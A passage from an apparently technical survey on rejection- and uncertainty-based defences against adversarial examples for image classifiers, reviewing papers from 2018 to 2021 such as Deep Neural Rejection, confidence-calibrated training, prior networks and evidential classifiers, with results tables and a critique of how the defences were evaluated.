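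Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) tested their method against an informed attacker in the paper that introduced it, *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*. Deep Neural Rejection attaches an SVM to each of three network layers. Each SVM gives every class a score, which falls as the input's representation moves away from that class's training examples. Another SVM combines these scores, and the system rejects the input if no combined score exceeds a threshold. Unlike SafetyNet, the method needs no adversarial examples for training. In the experiments, the threshold rejected 10% of unaltered images.

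The attack lowered the score of the right class and raised the score of the strongest wrong class, within an L2 limit. It ignored the option to reject, so it moved images towards regions where the system would accept a wrong answer with the highest possible score. Small changes moved images away from all the training classes, and the system rejected more of them as the changes grew. Beyond a certain size, the defence failed because the attacked images had become indistinguishable from the training images in the layers it examined. These trained networks showed the same pattern as the weak and strong attacks in the three-class example. Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than an earlier method that used only the last layer, and both did better than an undefended network.

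### Training a classifier to lose confidence

The detectors so far were additions to a finished network. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, changed the training of the classifier itself. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right class with high confidence everywhere within the attack limit ε. Just outside that limit, an attacker may find confident errors. Stutz and colleagues instead taught the network to become less confident as an image moves in the direction of an attack, so that the system can reject it. For an attacked image at L-infinity distance d from the original, the network learns to output

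λ · (all probability on the right class) + (1 − λ) · (equal probabilities), where λ = (1 − d/ε)^10

With ten classes, the target for the right class is 1 on the clean image. It falls to about 0.41 when the change reaches a tenth of the limit ε, and at half the limit it is 0.10, the same as for every other class. The hope was that the network would keep giving flat predictions for changes larger than ε and for kinds of attack it had not been trained on.

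A classifier that rejects uncertain inputs will reject low-confidence errors, so a fair test needs an attack that seeks high-confidence errors. Stutz and colleagues used PGD to maximise the probability of the most probable wrong class, instead of only lowering the probability of the right class. They ran up to seven attacks with up to 50 random starts each, and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. They set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the correctly classified clean images passed.

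The percentages below are error rates after rejection, counting only images for which the system accepts at least one version after the attacks. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. For the middle column, half of each training batch consisted of attacked images.

| Test set and attack limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 (used in training) | 100.0 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
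| MNIST, L-infinity 0.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.9 |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 99.9 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| SVHN, L2 2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |

The column for ordinary training directly measures overconfident adversarial errors in standard classifiers. Within a limit of 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255, the attacks made the system accept a wrong answer for practically every image.

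Confidence-calibrated training helped most against attacks not used in training. Against the CIFAR-10 attack used in training, it did slightly worse than adversarial training, and against an attack twice as large it hardly helped. The results also depended heavily on the effort put into the attack. On SVHN, the best single run against the confidence-calibrated network found accepted errors for 23.6% of the images, while all the runs together found them for 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Since the extra runs found so many more errors in the confidence-calibrated network, its true error rate may well be higher still.

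### Two coupled scores

Pang and colleagues set out to reject errors, and began with the "true confidence", the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. When confidence is above one half, true confidence would identify errors perfectly. Since the probabilities add up to 1, true confidence is above one half if the prediction is right and below one half if it is wrong.

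Nobody knows the correct class at prediction time, so Pang and colleagues trained an extra output, A, to estimate the ratio of true confidence to confidence. This ratio is 1 for a correct prediction and lower for a wrong one. The product of confidence and A is the rectified confidence, and the system uses it together with ordinary confidence. They proved that rectified confidence is above one half for every correct prediction and below one half for every wrong one, provided that

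- A is within ξ/2 of the true ratio, for some ξ below 1, and
- confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ).

With ξ = 0.5, A may be off by up to 0.25, and confidence must exceed 2/3. A correct prediction then has a rectified confidence above 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5. For a wrong prediction with confidence c, the true confidence is at most 1 − c, and the error in A adds at most 0.25c. Its rectified confidence is therefore at most 1 − 0.75c, which is below 0.5 because c exceeds 2/3.

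The proof is sound, but it assumes that A is accurate enough, which is most of what a defender needs. A is the output of a network, so an attacker can try to make it inaccurate while changing the label. The system cannot check whether A is accurate enough on a new input, because that would require knowing the correct class.

In practice, rectified confidence helped only slightly. Pang and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of correct predictions and attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. Accuracy on the accepted images was 57.30% with ordinary confidence and 58.21% with rectified confidence. Under a shorter attack, rejecting by true confidence would have given 88.75%, compared with 57.23% for ordinary confidence, so the learned estimate achieved very little of the possible gain. For the ordinarily trained network, rejecting by confidence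 lowered accuracy under attack from 0.22% to 0.18%.

One of their results looks much better, but it comes from a test in which the attack was not designed to evade rejection. Under AutoAttack, rejection raised accuracy from 48.62% to 84.32%. AutoAttack returns the clean original whenever it fails to change the label, so all the correct answers were for clean images. The score only had to distinguish these from images that had just been pushed into a wrong class.

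Pang and colleagues also tried five attacks that targeted the label and the rejection score together, and reported that their method still did better than the alternatives. In another test, the smallest L-infinity change they found that both altered the label and avoided rejection was about 2.6 times as large as the change needed to alter the label alone. For this test they set the rejection threshold at the median score of the training images, which is far stricter than accepting 95% of correct predictions.

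### How much rejection can add

Many papers nevertheless reported large gains from rejection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a way to check such claims without attacking each system. He calls a classifier with a reject option robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every version of the image changed by up to ε. He then shows how to construct, from any such classifier, another that never rejects.

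The new classifier first runs the old one and returns its label if there is one. If the old classifier rejects the input, the new one searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the old classifier accepts, and returns that input's label.

Suppose that ε is 8 brightness levels and an attacker has changed an image by at most 4. The search covers inputs up to 4 levels from the attacked image, so everything it examines is within 8 levels of the clean one. The old classifier rejects or correctly labels everything in that range, and any label that the search finds is therefore right. The search must find one, because the clean image is itself within 4 levels and the old classifier accepts it. Robustness with rejection at 8 levels thus gives robustness without rejection at 4. (The argument is the same as in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct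 half as many.)

For a neural network the search is an intractable optimisation problem, so the construction is impractical to deploy, but it helps in judging claims. A claim of 90% accuracy with rejection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that 90% is achievable without rejection at 4/255, given unlimited computing time. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% without rejection at 4/255.

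Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best known. One paper's figures came to at least 75% accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks of size 2.9. That implies 75% accuracy without rejection at size 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. On MNIST, another paper reported good detection of L2 changes of up to 8.9. This is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could simply replace the image with one of another digit. Tramèr attributes such results mainly to weak or missing adaptive attacks.

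The reduction does not prove any of the 12 claims false. One of these detectors might work as claimed, which would be a breakthrough in robust classification, although the resulting classifier would need an enormous amount of computation for each prediction. Tramèr doubts this because a lack of training data, rather than computation, seems to limit current robust classifiers. Pang and colleagues replied that estimating A may be easier than classifying robustly, but they expected that making A reliable under every permitted change would be about as hard as building a classifier with proven robustness.

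Rejection can still help within these bounds. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives one that is robust with rejection at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. In his figures for the best CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under L-infinity attacks of size 4/255 was 79%, and ideal rejection could raise it to 85%, the classifier's accuracy at 2/255. At an L2 size of 1.7, the classifier alone would score at most 30% and ideal rejection would raise this to 66%, but the system would also accept and correctly label only 66% of clean images.

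As expected, classifiers with mathematically proven robustness do better when they can reject uncertain inputs, but the gain is small. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best proven accuracy was 33% without rejection and 37% with it.

### What it costs to reject

Tramèr's definition allows a system to reject any altered image without penalty, however slight the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, objected that rejection often causes problems. If a driverless car rejects an image of a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to intervene. An attacker who wants to disrupt a service may only need to make it reject everything.

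Confidence-calibrated training was vulnerable in this way. Chen and colleagues found that on MNIST, the system rejected only 1.82% of clean digits, but changes of at most 0.02, or about five brightness levels, could make it reject 99.3% of the test digits. This is unsurprising, because the model is trained to lower its confidence steeply after even a small change.

Their remedy was to make the penalty for rejecting an image depend on how much the image had been changed. In this "stratified" setting, rejecting a clean image counts as a full error, and the penalty falls or stays the same as the change grows. Their method rejects an input if a short PGD search within a small radius finds a point with a different predicted class. This approximates the rule in Tramèr's converse result, with a radius chosen so that most clean images are accepted. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness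 levels, and the method rejected about 5% of correctly classified clean images.

A narrow rejection band can help because an attacker must push an image all the way across it to get a wrong answer accepted. Suppose that every clean image lies at least 6 levels from the decision boundary, the attack limit is 8, and the system rejects anything within 2 levels of the boundary. A change of less than 4 levels leaves the image outside the band, and the system answers correctly. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must move the image at least 6 levels to reach the boundary and more than 2 beyond it, which exceeds the limit. Without rejection, any change that crossed the boundary would produce an error.

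Chen and colleagues evaluated all the methods with adaptive attacks. Some attacks altered images slightly to make the system reject them. Others made the system misclassify images with high confidence, so that it would accept them. The table gives the percentage of images on which each method failed, first with no rejection of an altered image counted as an error, and then with rejection counted as an error if the change was at most 5% of the attack limit. The attack limits were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

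| Method | MNIST, free | MNIST, with cost | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rejection by confidence | 8.4 | 8.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 16.8 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| Two coupled scores | 8.8 | 8.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial training, rejection by consistency check | 3.9 | 3.9 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

The coupled scores did no better here than a plain confidence threshold. Confidence-calibrated training did much worse than adversarial training even when rejection carried no penalty, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stronger attacks than those in the original paper. The method's 100% failure rate on CIFAR-10 should be read with some caution, because 5% of that attack limit is only 0.4 of a brightness level, and rounding to an 8-bit image would remove it. On MNIST the corresponding change is almost four levels,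 so the failure there is real.

The consistency check reduced the failure rate on CIFAR-10 by about seven percentage points, to 43.3%. This rate includes clean images that the system rejected or misclassified, as well as successful attacks. When the attack limit doubled to 16/255, the failure rate rose to 82.9%, compared with 89.5% for the same kind of training with a confidence threshold.

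## 2018 to 2019: evidential classifiers are reported to resist attack

The evidential classifier seemed to offer protection without an extra detector. Sensoy and colleagues trained it on ordinary labelled images, with a new output and a new loss, and reported in 2018 that it became uncertain when FGSM fooled it. Reports on prior networks, another type of Dirichlet-based classifier, were also encouraging, and by 2019 they included tests against adaptive attacks.

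### What the evidential loss rewards

For one training image, let y_k be 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class, and let p_k = α_k / S be the predicted probability of class k. Sets of class probabilities drawn at random from the Dirichlet distribution have an average squared distance from the y values of

sum over k of (y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

This average is the main part of the loss. Its first term is the prediction error, which falls when the network adds evidence for the right class or removes evidence from the strongest wrong class. Its second term is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. For given probabilities, the variance falls as S grows, so this term rewards more total evidence. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance term is always smaller than the error term, so the loss prioritizes fitting the labels. They also tried two losses based on logarithms,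 but these produced beliefs that were too high and results that were less stable.

With this average alone, a network could leave a good deal of evidence on wrong classes as long as the right class had more. The full loss therefore adds a penalty:

λ · KL(Dirichlet with parameters α̃, flat Dirichlet)

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are the same. The parameters α̃ equal the network's, except that the one for the right class is reset to 1. The KL term therefore penalizes only evidence for wrong classes. Its weight λ rises by 0.1 with each pass through the training data and stays at 1 from the tenth pass. If the penalty were at full strength from the start, the network could learn to give no evidence for images that it would later have learned to classify.

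The outputs from the earlier three-class example show how the terms combine. Here, each output is for a training image of class 1, and the penalty has full weight.

| Output | α | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | (28, 1, 1) | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.011 |
| No evidence | (1, 1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 |
| Narrowly wrong | (5, 6, 1) | 0.597 | 0.044 | 1.497 | 2.138 |
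| Wrong and confident | (1, 28, 1) | 1.807 | 0.004 | 4.111 | 5.922 |

Without the penalty, the narrowly wrong output would have a loss of 0.641, lower than the loss for no evidence. The penalty reverses that order, so a network that cannot classify a training image minimizes its loss by outputting no evidence.

A confident error has by far the highest loss in the table, but the loss is computed only on unaltered training images, not on the altered images within ε of them. A network could give 27 units of evidence for "horse" to a slightly altered image of a frog without any effect on its training loss. Any resistance to attack would have to be a side effect of what the network learned from unaltered images.

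### The 2018 experiment

The method worked well on images that had not been adversarially altered. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated the handwritten 1 that the softmax network had misread with high confidence, the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. After training on digits, it was also more uncertain than the other methods when shown letters. Its accuracy on MNIST was 99.3%, compared with 99.4% for the softmax network. On CIFAR5, which has five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, its accuracy was 83%, compared with the softmax network's 76%.

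Sensoy and colleagues then attacked the same trained networks with FGSM, using each network's own weights and a range of values of ε. The networks were versions of LeNet, with more filters for CIFAR5. They compared the evidential classifier with a standard classifier, a dropout network (which averages many runs with random units switched off) and Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights. They left out the deep ensemble because its training already included adversarial examples. To treat all the methods alike, they measured uncertainty by predictive entropy as a share of its maximum, rather than by vacuity.

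The results are curves of accuracy and entropy against the attack strength ε. Accuracy fell as ε increased. On MNIST, the dropout network kept the highest accuracy under attack, but it was overconfident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. The evidential classifier was less accurate but assigned very high uncertainty to its wrong predictions. On CIFAR5, it was again more uncertain about its errors, while the other networks were confident in theirs.

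Sensoy and colleagues concluded from this that their model was "clearly more robust to adversarial attacks on two different benchmark data sets". "Robust" usually means that a classifier keeps giving the right answer, and by that standard the dropout network did better on MNIST. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the evidential classifier's predictions had higher entropy when FGSM made them wrong. That would still be useful in a system that rejects uncertain inputs.

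Even for the narrower claim, a curve of entropy against ε does not show how many errors a system that rejects uncertain predictions would catch. It gives one average for each attack strength, not the spread across individual errors. If 80% of the wrong answers had maximum entropy and the other 20% had none, their average entropy would be 80% of the maximum, but the system would still accept a fifth of the errors. A test of rejection would set an entropy threshold on clean images and count the wrong answers under attack that fall below it.

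The choice of attack, FGSM, is a bigger problem. Because FGSM takes only one step, it often leaves the altered image close to a class boundary, where entropy is high anyway. With five classes, a tie between the top two gives at least 43% of the maximum entropy, even if the network has learned nothing about attacks. FGSM is also designed only to change the predicted label, whereas an attacker facing a rejection rule would try to make the network confident in the wrong answer.

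The evidential output may have weakened FGSM further. Sensoy and colleagues suggest using a ReLU to keep the evidence non-negative. If a clean image produces evidence only for its own class, the ReLU holds the other outputs at zero, and a tiny change to the image leaves them there. The gradient then contains no information about how to create evidence for a wrong class. A single step along that gradient can only aim to reduce the evidence for the right class, which moves the output towards "I do not know". The high entropy would then partly reflect a weakness in the attack, much as rounded gradients had once made defensive distillation look strong. The experiment does not test this explanation. An attacker could avoid this problem by using the outputs before the ReLU.

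FGSM can still expose a bad classifier. The maxout networks of 2014 made errors under it with an average confidence above 96%. A classifier that stays uncertain under FGSM avoids this failure, but it may not withstand an attack with more steps or a better objective.

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues later extended the evidential approach to numerical predictions in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020). They found that the model's uncertainty about depth in photographs rose as FGSM attacks grew stronger, but said they did not intend the experiment as a proposed defence against state-of-the-art attacks.

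### Prior networks and the first iterated attacks

Softmax probabilities are also the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, but ordinary training on labels fixes only the ratios between its parameters and leaves S undetermined. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) describes prior networks, which are trained with explicit targets for both the ratios and S. For a training image, the target is a Dirichlet distribution concentrated near the corner of the right class. Prior networks also train on an extra set of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, images, which the evidential classifier doesn't need. The target for these images is the flat Dirichlet distribution. The loss is the sum of the KL divergences from these targets.

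S was meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty described earlier by being large for an image that is ambiguous between familiar classes and small for an unfamiliar one.

Later that year, Malinin and Gales (2018) argued in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial examples count as unfamiliar inputs. Natural photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and an adversarial change usually moves a photograph off it. A network that is uncertain everywhere off the surface would assign the altered photograph high uncertainty, which would expose the attack. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to change the predicted label while leaving the uncertainty scores unchanged, and few altered images might do both.

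They tested this on CIFAR-10 with four classifiers that had similar error rates on clean images, between 8.0% and 8.5%:

- a standard classifier
- a dropout version of the same network
- a prior network that used CIFAR-100, a collection with different classes, as its out-of-distribution data
- a prior network that was also trained on FGSM images as out-of-distribution data

Their measure, the joint success rate, counts an attack only if it changes the label and the system does not reject the attacked image. They set the rejection threshold so that this rate equals the share of clean images that the system rejects. If every attack changes the label and the system is exactly as certain about attacked images as about clean ones, the rate is 50%. A higher rate means the system is more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones.

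All four classifiers, including the standard one, detected FGSM attacks. Malinin and Gales then ran two iterated versions of FGSM for ten steps each. Against the standard classifier and the dropout network, the joint success rate passed 90% even for small changes. This means that, at the threshold used, the system would reject more than 90% of clean images and accept wrong answers for more than 90% of attacked ones. The rate peaked at 80% for the ordinary prior network, at a change of 30 brightness levels, and at 15% for the prior network trained on FGSM images.

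A plain softmax network withstood an FGSM attack but failed almost completely when the attack took ten steps, so the FGSM test in the 2018 evidential experiment is weak evidence of resistance to multi-step attacks. The ordinary prior network also failed, although it had been trained to be uncertain about unfamiliar photographs. Malinin and Gales attributed this to its out-of-distribution training data, which were all natural images and so included no examples off the surface where natural images lie.

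For every classifier, attacks computed on one copy of a network had low joint success rates when used against another copy trained from a different random start. This matters for an attacker who cannot see the real network, but the attacks were not designed to transfer. Carlini and Wagner had earlier found that attacks were much more likely to transfer when they had to give the wrong class a larger lead.

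The paper also includes an early adaptive attack. The attacker takes the classifier's output for the clean image and swaps the values of the two most probable classes. This changes the prediction to the second most probable class but leaves every uncertainty score the same, as in the strong attack of the three-class example. The attacker then searches for an altered image that produces the swapped output. With up to 100 steps and changes of up to 40 brightness levels, the search achieved the new prediction for almost every image against the standard classifier, 45% of images against the ordinary prior network, and 40% against the prior network trained on FGSM images.

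Malinin and Gales concluded that, with appropriate measures of uncertainty, "adversarial attacks are not a great security concern", though they also called for tests against stronger evasive attacks. That conclusion was premature. They attacked the standard classifier by trying to match the swapped probabilities, and the prior networks by trying to match the swapped Dirichlet distribution. A year later, they found that matching the Dirichlet distribution gives the weaker attack. Some of the prior networks' apparent advantage may therefore have come from the use of a weaker attack against them.

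### Training on attacked images labelled as uncertain

The original loss for prior networks, which uses the forward KL divergence, made them hard to train on many classes. Suppose an image could equally well belong to class 1 or class 2. Some similar training images have a target near the first corner of the triangle, and others have a target near the second. The loss pushes the network to cover both corners with one Dirichlet distribution, which it can do only by spreading the distribution out and lowering S. The network's output for an ambiguous image then resembles its output for an unfamiliar one.

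Malinin and Gales, in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), swapped the two distributions in the KL divergence. The effective target is then the average of the targets' parameters. If the two targets are (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1), their average is (51, 51, 1). S remains 103, so the network predicts with high confidence that the first two classes are about equally likely.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the error rate fell from 14.7% with the forward loss to 7.5% with the reverse loss, compared with 8.0% for a standard classifier. The researchers measured detection of unfamiliar images by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. After training on CIFAR-10, the new prior network reached 98.2% on images of house numbers, compared with 89.5% for an ensemble of five standard networks. It reached 95.7% on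 each of two other sets, where the ensemble reached 93.2% and 90.3%. But a prior network trained on CIFAR-100 could hardly distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 57.8% compared with the ensemble's 76.5%. The researchers partly attributed this to the choice of out-of-distribution training data.

To train against attacks, they replaced the out-of-distribution images with attacked versions of the training images. The network was trained to predict the right class for these, but with very little evidence. With ten classes, the target for a clean image has a parameter of 101 for the right class and 1 for each of the others. For an attacked image, the right class's parameter is only 2, so its target probability falls from 0.92 to 0.18 and vacuity rises from 0.09 to 0.91. Confidence-calibrated training, from the same year, also trained a network to be less confident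 under attack, but it flattened a single set of probabilities and had no parameter sum S to reduce.

The training attacks were single FGSM steps of random size towards a random wrong class. Malinin and Gales aimed these steps at a sharply concentrated prediction of that class, so training included attacks designed to produce confident errors. They chose one-step attacks because iterated ones would have made training much slower.

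The test attack was stronger than the one used in training. It was PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, and it ran for up to 1,000 steps and changed pixels by up to 30 brightness levels. It was again designed to swap the two leading classes. Standard networks, with and without adversarial training, ended at a joint success rate of 0.5, so their uncertainty scores no longer separated attacked images from clean ones. Dropout made them only slightly harder to attack. The prior network was at 0.25 on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 steps and had a smaller advantage on CIFAR-100. Attacks transferred from another copy of the network failed entirely.

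This is better evidence than the FGSM experiments because the attacker knew about the rejection rule and had many steps to evade it. The limit was also almost four times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. Yet a joint success rate of 0.25 means the system rejects a quarter of clean images and still accepts a wrong answer for a quarter of the attacked ones. A more practical threshold that rejected only 5% of clean images would let through at least as many attacks, and probably more.

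The paper therefore claims only that a successful adaptive attack takes more computation against these prior networks than against the alternatives, not that such attacks become impossible. This may deter an attacker who must alter thousands of images quickly, but one who needs a single wrong answer can run many more steps.

The researchers did not try an obvious improvement to the attack, which was to reward a wrong label together with low mutual information. The system rejected inputs by mutual information, which depends on S as well as on the probabilities, but the attack matched only the swapped probabilities and did not directly optimize S. They had also tried matching the whole Dirichlet distribution, but two distributions concentrated in different corners barely overlap, which probably made that search harder. Switching from an L-infinity limit to an L2 limit made the attacks marginally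 more successful. The researchers left an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack to future work.

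## 2020 to 2021: Dirichlet-based classifiers fail under stronger attacks

The evidential classifier's reputation for resisting attack came from tests with FGSM, and among Dirichlet-based classifiers only prior networks had been tested against multi-step attacks. Kopetzki and colleagues attacked four types of Dirichlet-based classifier with PGD. They posted the study as a preprint in October 2020 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2021. They asked whether low uncertainty indicates a correct prediction, whether high uncertainty reveals an attack, and whether uncertainty scores still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when someone attacks those scores. In the published version, they answer no to all three. The figures below come from the preprint, where their answers were the same.

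The study covered more than 138,800 attack settings across datasets, models, attacks, attack sizes and training runs, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (Charpentier, 2024), a dissertation by one of the study's authors.

### Four classifiers and two kinds of attack

Two of the four types are the evidential classifier (EvNet) and the prior network (PriorNet). When PriorNet was trained on CIFAR-10, its unfamiliar training images came from CIFAR-100.

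- The posterior network (PostNet) compresses each input to six numbers and estimates, separately for each class, how dense the training data are at that point. Higher density gives more evidence.
- The distilled network (DDNet) learns to imitate an ensemble of five standard networks. Its Dirichlet distribution should be narrow where the five agree and wide where they disagree.

Kopetzki and colleagues trained each type five times and averaged the results. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST and two tabular datasets, Sensorless Drive and Segment. Each example in Sensorless Drive consists of 49 measurements of the current in a motor and belongs to one of 11 classes. Each example in Segment has 18 attributes describing a region of an image.

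A label attack searches for a small change to the input that raises the cross-entropy, so that the predicted class becomes wrong. An uncertainty attack does not use the label and instead raises or lowers the differential entropy. The study's main results use L2 limits between 0.1 and 4.0, with input values from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.5 is very close to 128/255, which later became the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A limit of 4.0 allows every input value to change by about 18 brightness levels on average.

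### How to read AUC-PR

The study reports most results as the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR). This measure is convenient for comparing classifiers because it requires no rejection threshold, but it is easy to misread.

Suppose we rank a classifier's four predictions, three of them correct, from most to least certain. At each point down the list, precision is the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct predictions found so far. AUC-PR averages the precision as recall goes from 0 to 100%. If the wrong prediction comes last, precision is 100% at each correct one, so AUC-PR is 100%. If the wrong prediction comes first, precision at the three correct ones is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so AUC-PR is still 64%.

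The worst possible ranking therefore does not score zero. In a long list, let p be the share of positives, the items that should come first. A random order scores p on average. In a completely inverted order, all the negatives come before the first positive. After a fraction r of the positives has appeared, precision is

rp / (1 − p + rp)

Averaging this over r from 0 to 1 gives the lowest possible AUC-PR:

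1 + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) / p

An AUC-PR score means little without the share of positives. Chance level is 90 and the lowest possible score is 74 when 90% of examples are positive, compared with 10 and 5 when 10% are. A score of 20 would therefore be impossible in the first case and twice chance level in the second.

AUROC avoids this difficulty because it compares one random item from each group, so random guessing always scores 50% and the lowest possible score is always 0. The preprint reports AUROC only for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For the other two questions, the reader has to work out both values from the group sizes.

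### Certainty stops indicating correctness

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the evidential classifier's Dirichlet strength S separated correct predictions from errors well, with an AUC-PR of 97.9. Under PGD label attacks at a limit of 0.5, the AUC-PR fell to 10.2. Most of this fall reflects a loss of accuracy, from 89.8% to 11.5%. Correct predictions are the positives here, so the chance-level AUC-PR equals the accuracy and also fell to 11.5.

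The table lists each AUC-PR next to the accuracy, which is also the chance level for AUC-PR. The floors come from the formula above and are approximate because the other figures are averages over five runs.

| Classifier | Clean: accuracy | Clean: AUC-PR | Limit 0.2: accuracy | Limit 0.2: AUC-PR | Limit 0.5: accuracy | Limit 0.5: AUC-PR | Limit 0.5: floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 89.8 | 97.9 | 48.8 | 57.2 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
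| Posterior | 89.5 | 98.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 | 13.2 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Distilled | 86.1 | 97.6 | 59.1 | 78.3 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 11.0 |
| Prior | 88.2 | 92.9 | 68.4 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 33.9 |

At a limit of 0.2, S still gave some information about whether a prediction was correct in every classifier except the prior network. At 0.5, it gave almost none in the evidential classifier, whose score was a little below chance. Rejecting images by a threshold on S would therefore leave the error rate among accepted images near 88%, however many were rejected.

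The posterior and prior networks did worse than that. Their scores are close to the lowest possible value, which means their wrong predictions mostly had more evidence than their correct ones. Rejecting the images with the least evidence would therefore mainly have removed correct predictions.

The prior network kept far more of its accuracy than the others, but this may overstate its robustness, since the gradients that PGD follows can vanish in very confident networks.

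The inversion was clearest on the motor data. Attacks with a limit of 0.1, which changed each measurement by an average of about 1.4% of its range, cut the evidential classifier's accuracy from 99.0% to 35.3%. Its AUC-PR using S was 23.2, near the floor of about 20, and the posterior network's was 7.0, near its floor of 6.9. MNIST was much harder to attack, and every classifier still classified at least 96.8% of the digits correctly at a limit of 0.5.

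The evidential classifier looked better under FGSM. At a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 29.6% and differential entropy had an AUC-PR of 32.7, slightly above the chance level, which equals the accuracy. At a limit of 4.0 the gap was wider, with an AUC-PR of 19.7 and an accuracy of 13.4%. This fits the 2018 experiment, in which the evidential classifier's errors under FGSM had high entropy.

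### Uncertainty rarely reveals the attack

Even if uncertainty cannot separate right answers from wrong ones among attacked images, it might still separate attacked images from clean ones, though whether it should is debatable. Charpentier argues that a classifier should ideally give an attacked image the right label and the same uncertainty as the clean version, since a person sees no difference between them. But a classifier that gets the label wrong should at least become uncertain.

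For this test, Kopetzki and colleagues ranked clean and attacked versions of the images by uncertainty. With equal numbers of each, chance is 50 and the floor is 30.7. These are the AUC-PR scores for CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.2 | PGD, 0.5 | PGD, 1.0 | PGD, 4.0 | FGSM, 0.5 | FGSM, 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 48.4 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
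| Posterior | 63.4 | 66.9 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 | 65.7 | 73.8 |
| Distilled | 55.8 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 31.4 | 69.1 | 76.5 |
| Prior | 53.3 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 35.4 | 68.5 | 62.5 |

The evidential classifier was slightly more certain about attacked images than about clean ones at every attack size. With the posterior network, small changes were somewhat detectable and larger ones were not, as with the weak and strong attacks in the three-class example. At attack size 4.0, its score of 31.2 was close to the minimum, so it was more certain about nearly every attacked image than about nearly every clean one. A system that rejects uncertain inputs would reject the clean images first.

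For PGD, the preprint's table gives the same 24 numbers for differential entropy and for S, to the last decimal. One set is probably a copying error, because two different scores are unlikely to agree so exactly and do not on the other datasets. The mutual information results support the same conclusion as these figures for three of the four classifiers. The evidential classifier, for example, scored between 42.2 and 48.7. The exception was the posterior network, whose mutual information was no better than chance up to a limit of 0.5 but reached 80.7 at 4.0.

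Kopetzki and colleagues concluded that none of the classifiers could detect PGD label attacks with any of the scores they used. This conclusion is fair for CIFAR-10 at the usual attack size but too strong in general. On MNIST, the prior network's differential entropy scored 82.9 at a limit of 4.0, where the network's accuracy was only 4.8%. The distilled network scored 86.3 with almost no correct answers, and the evidential classifier scored 59.8.

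The posterior network also detected very large attacks on the motor data, with a score of 99.0 at an attack size of 4.0. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that its density estimate explains its better results on heavily altered tabular data. But an attacker has no reason to make such a large change, because at a size of 0.5 the network's accuracy had already fallen to 4.0%, and its detection score was 36.9.

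These label attacks did not even try to keep uncertainty low, so a well-designed adaptive attack could be harder still to detect.

### Attacks on the uncertainty score

The remaining test covered unfamiliar inputs, which a system should reject regardless of the class it predicts. Kopetzki and colleagues trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN's house-number images as the unfamiliar inputs. They ran two separate uncertainty attacks, one altering CIFAR-10 images to raise their differential entropy and make them look unfamiliar, and the other altering SVHN images to lower their differential entropy and make them look familiar.

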